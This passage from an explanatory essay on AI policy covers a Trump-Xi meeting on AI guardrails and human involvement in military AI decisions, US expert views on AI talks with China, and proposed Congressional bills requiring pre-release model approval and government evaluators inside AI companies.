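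Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule would restrict military use of AI without limiting its capabilities.

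American experts disagree about whether these talks could lead to limits. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing has little willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment also rejects a grand bargain, but it sees a change since the first talks in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab now tests models for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said its results resembled his company's. Shared findings like these could raise both governments' estimates of the danger, and those estimates matter more to the leader's decision than trust does.

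Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Barnett's argument implies that approval at that stage could come too late for the most dangerous models, because they would already exist. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, comes closer to pacing. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. At Ho's best guess for the rate of progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about thirtyfold in that time.
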